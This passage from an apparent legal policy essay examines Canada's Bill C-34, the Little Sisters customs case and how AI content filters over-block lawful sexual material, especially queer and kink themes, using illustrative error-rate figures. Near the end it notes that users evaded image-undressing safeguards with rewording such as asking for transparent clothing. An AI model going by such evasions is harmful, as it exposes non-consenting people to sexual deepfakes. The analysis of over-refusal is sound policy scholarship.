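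Some critics think the bill does too little. The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids' online safety* calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights. Griffin (2026) reported in *'Waiting too long'* that young people were among those asking the government to strengthen the bill. Emily Laidlaw advised the committee to state in the bill that safety plans must deal with addictive design, recommendation systems and content moderation.

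Much of the committee's debate about expression has concerned hate speech. The government can answer that the bill lets social media companies stop promoting hate speech instead of removing it. Taylor Owen of McGill University asked MPs, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" That is a good answer for a social media feed, but it does not work for a chatbot, which cannot show a picture to fewer people when only one person asked for it.

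### Little Sisters and the border

Canadian customs officers have already applied Butler's standard to material before it reached readers. Customs law banned the import of anything obscene under the Criminal Code, so officers had to decide which books and videos met that definition. They kept stopping most shipments to Little Sisters, a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver, according to LEAF's *Little Sisters Book & Art Emporium v. Minister of Justice*. According to the legal magazine Lexpert, the shop argued that this was an unacceptable prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication or sale, and that it discriminated against gay men and lesbians.

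In *Little Sisters Book & Art Emporium v. Canada* (2000), Justice Binnie wrote for the Supreme Court of Canada's majority that customs officers had targeted the Little Sisters bookshop without any evidence that gay and lesbian erotica was more likely to be obscene than heterosexual erotica. They had not watched shops selling hard-core heterosexual material as closely, even though the Vancouver Public Library stocked much of what Little Sisters sold and little of what those shops sold. Customs assigned too few officers to the work, trained them poorly, let its manual fall out of date and had no workable procedure for books that were mostly text. Binnie found that this treatment violated the shop's rights to free expression and equality.

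The majority nevertheless upheld most of the customs law because it thought officials could apply the law without violating anyone's rights. Binnie rejected the argument that a standard clear enough for a judge might be too vague for an officer working alone with a manual. He also pointed out that customs law only delayed lawful books, whereas the law in Butler banned material outright.

The shop did win on the burden of proof. Customs law required an importer to show that a book was not obscene, and the government did not try to justify this rule. The Court held that the rule could not apply to obscenity, so anyone who alleged that a book was obscene had to prove it.

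The Court did not grant an injunction ordering Customs to change its practices, because the evidence was six years old and the government said it had since fixed the problems. Justice Binnie suggested that the shop could use the Court's findings as a "solid platform" for further legal action. Justice Iacobucci, writing for three judges who dissented in part, thought the record of abuse was so extensive that Parliament had to put proper safeguards in the law itself.

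The shop went back to court over later seizures and asked for an order making the government pay its legal costs in advance. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed its appeal in *Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium v. Commissioner of Customs and Revenue* (2007). Binnie was one of the two dissenters.

### How the precedent applies to filters

A government defending a filtering duty would rely on Binnie's distinction between a law and its administration, arguing that Parliament required only adequate measures and that any company blocking lawful pictures was applying the law badly. But that argument is weaker for AI providers than it was for Customs, for several reasons.

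Customs held books at the border and eventually released the lawful ones. When a model refuses a request, no material exists to release. A user may be able to reword the prompt, but if the filter keeps blocking the subject, the user cannot get the material from that model.

Binnie also trusted the minister responsible for Customs to correct the officers, who were government employees bound by the Charter. An AI company's moderators do not work for a minister, and a user could not sue the company for violating the Charter, though they could challenge the statute that led to the filter or perhaps complain under human rights legislation. These differences strengthen the case for Iacobucci's view that the safeguards belong in the statute.

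Finally, more officers and better manuals would have prevented many of the failures at Customs. But any filter that must judge millions of outputs will make some mistakes even if the company runs it well, so a court should count those mistakes as effects of the law.

If a service blocks a picture and offers an appeal, the user typically has to persuade the company that the picture is lawful. In Little Sisters, the government could not justify placing a similar burden of proof on importers.

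### Queer and kink material

Companies typically build a content filter by training software on examples that people have labelled. If those people tend to rate two men kissing as more sexual than a man and a woman kissing, the software will probably learn to do the same. That bias would affect more people than the bias of a single customs officer inspecting parcels, because the filter applies to every user of the service.

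A filter that applied Butler's words about subordination and humiliation literally would also block many depictions of consensual dominance and submission, often called kink. A court would go on to assess the risk of harm, as the Quebec Court of Appeal did with the photographs in Latreille, but software that recognises objects such as ropes and leather cannot make that assessment.

Bill C-34 does not require filters for degrading material, but a cautious company might block it anyway to reduce the chance of missing material the bill does cover. For social media services, the Commission must consider whether safety measures are discriminatory. The chatbot duty has no equivalent requirement, and a chatbot's safety plan would not have to include how much lawful content the service had blocked unless regulations required it. Little Sisters could point to seized parcels and compare its treatment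 with that of other shops, whereas chatbot users cannot see what the chatbot has refused other people. They would struggle to prove discrimination unless the company had to publish its error rates.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 sexual images or passages of text in a month, and 1 percent of them are unlawful. A filter catches 95 percent of the unlawful outputs and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the lawful ones.

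| | Outputs | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Lawful | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,300 | 970,700 |

Of the 29,300 outputs the filter blocks, 19,800, or about two thirds, are lawful, even though it classifies about 98 percent of all outputs correctly. Lawful outputs outnumber unlawful ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

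The company could choose a more lenient setting that catches 80 percent of unlawful outputs and blocks 0.5 percent of lawful ones. It would then block 8,000 unlawful outputs and 4,950 lawful ones. The strict setting would catch 1,500 more unlawful outputs but block 14,850 more lawful ones, or about ten for each additional unlawful output caught.

An average error rate can also hide discrimination. Suppose 50,000 of the 990,000 lawful outputs have queer or kink themes, and the strict filter wrongly blocks 5,000 of them, or 10 percent. It also wrongly blocks 14,800 of the other 940,000, or about 1.6 percent. The overall error rate is still 2 percent, but the filter is about six times as likely to block lawful material by mistake if it has queer or kink themes.

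Human reviewers could correct many of these errors. Checking everything the strict filter blocked would take about 490 hours a month at one minute per item, or roughly three full-time employees. A large company could afford that, but its staff would have to read users' sexual conversations, which many users would consider worse than a mistaken refusal.

### Minimal impairment and the final balance

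No Canadian court has set an acceptable error rate, so these figures do not establish whether a filtering duty is constitutional. At the minimal impairment stage, the government would have to explain why a more lenient setting, a second check of doubtful outputs or a narrower list of banned content would not be enough. Its case would be weak if it had never asked companies for their error rates.

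The design of the penalties would also affect how much lawful material a company blocks. If the regulator can fine a company for the 500 unlawful outputs it misses but ignores the 19,800 lawful outputs it blocks, the company will choose the strict setting. The due diligence defence reduces that pressure, since a company that has taken reasonable care does not have to block every doubtful output. OpenMedia's proposal would reduce it further by requiring both the company and the Commission to consider the lawful outputs.

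In the final balance, the harm the filter prevents matters more than the number of outputs it blocks. If the 9,500 unlawful outputs are convincing sexual images of real people who did not consent, blocking them could spare thousands of people a serious injury. A court might accept 19,800 mistaken refusals to prevent that harm, particularly if most users could get what they wanted by changing a word or two. It would probably accept even more to stop images made from photographs of abused children.

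If the 9,500 outputs are degrading images of invented adults, the benefit of blocking them depends on the disputed theory that such images change viewers' attitudes. Many of the users would have kept the images to themselves. The duty restricts lawful expression as much as before, and the burden may fall heavily on artists and sexual minorities, whose work a filter is more likely to block by mistake. A court that took the final balancing step seriously would have difficulty upholding the duty, even if it accepted that Parliament had a reasonable basis for fearing harm.

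### Narrower duties

A takedown duty applies to an image that a user has already posted, so a person can look at it and the user can defend it. The Government of Canada (2026) applies this duty to sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material because a single item can cause "substantial and lasting harm". Under Bill C-34, a company must remove a reported image within 24 hours unless the report is frivolous, made in bad faith or a duplicate, so the image usually comes down before anyone decides whether it breaks the rules. A false report could therefore take a lawful picture offline for a while. The Court accepted a similar delay in Little Sisters, and here the person who posted the picture can ask for a second decision. The main weakness of takedown is that other people may already have copied the image.

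Labelling restricts expression least, because the picture stays available. It helps when the danger is deception, as with a fake video of a politician, but it does much less to spare a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake from humiliation. The bill sensibly requires the Commission to consider how often a company labels genuine pictures as synthetic, a kind of error check that the chatbot duty lacks.

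Age limits leave adults free to make and view lawful material, though they may have to give up some privacy to prove their age. The bill would require age checks only for visual material that focuses on genitals or the anal region for a sexual purpose, so a chatbot that produced only erotic text would not need them. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the United Kingdom already requires highly effective age checks on services that publish pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot. Such rules are relatively easy to justify as protection for children, but they don't address the harm described in Butler, which came from adults. They also may not keep all children out. Schuler cites studies finding that 70 to 85 percent of Australians under 16 were still on social media a year after a ban.

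A duty to refuse to undress real people is the one most closely tied to the strongest evidence of harm. The company only has to recognise that a user has uploaded a photograph of someone and asked for a version without clothes, not decide whether an image is degrading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 of the million requests are of this kind, and that in 4,750 of them the person shown has not consented. A service that refused all 5,000 would block 250 lawful outputs, or 5 percent of the total blocked, compared with about two thirds for the general filter. It could block fewer lawful outputs by letting people prove that the photograph is of themselves.

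This narrower duty would also miss more unlawful output. The general filter caught 9,500 of the 10,000 unlawful outputs, while refusing to undress people would stop fewer than half. Users could get around a badly drafted rule by asking for transparent clothing, as they did with Grok, or by typing a celebrity's name without uploading a photograph. Parliament could extend the duty to realistic sexual images of anyone the user identifies. The service would then have to work out whether a name or description referred to a real person, and it would sometimes mistake fictional people for real ones.
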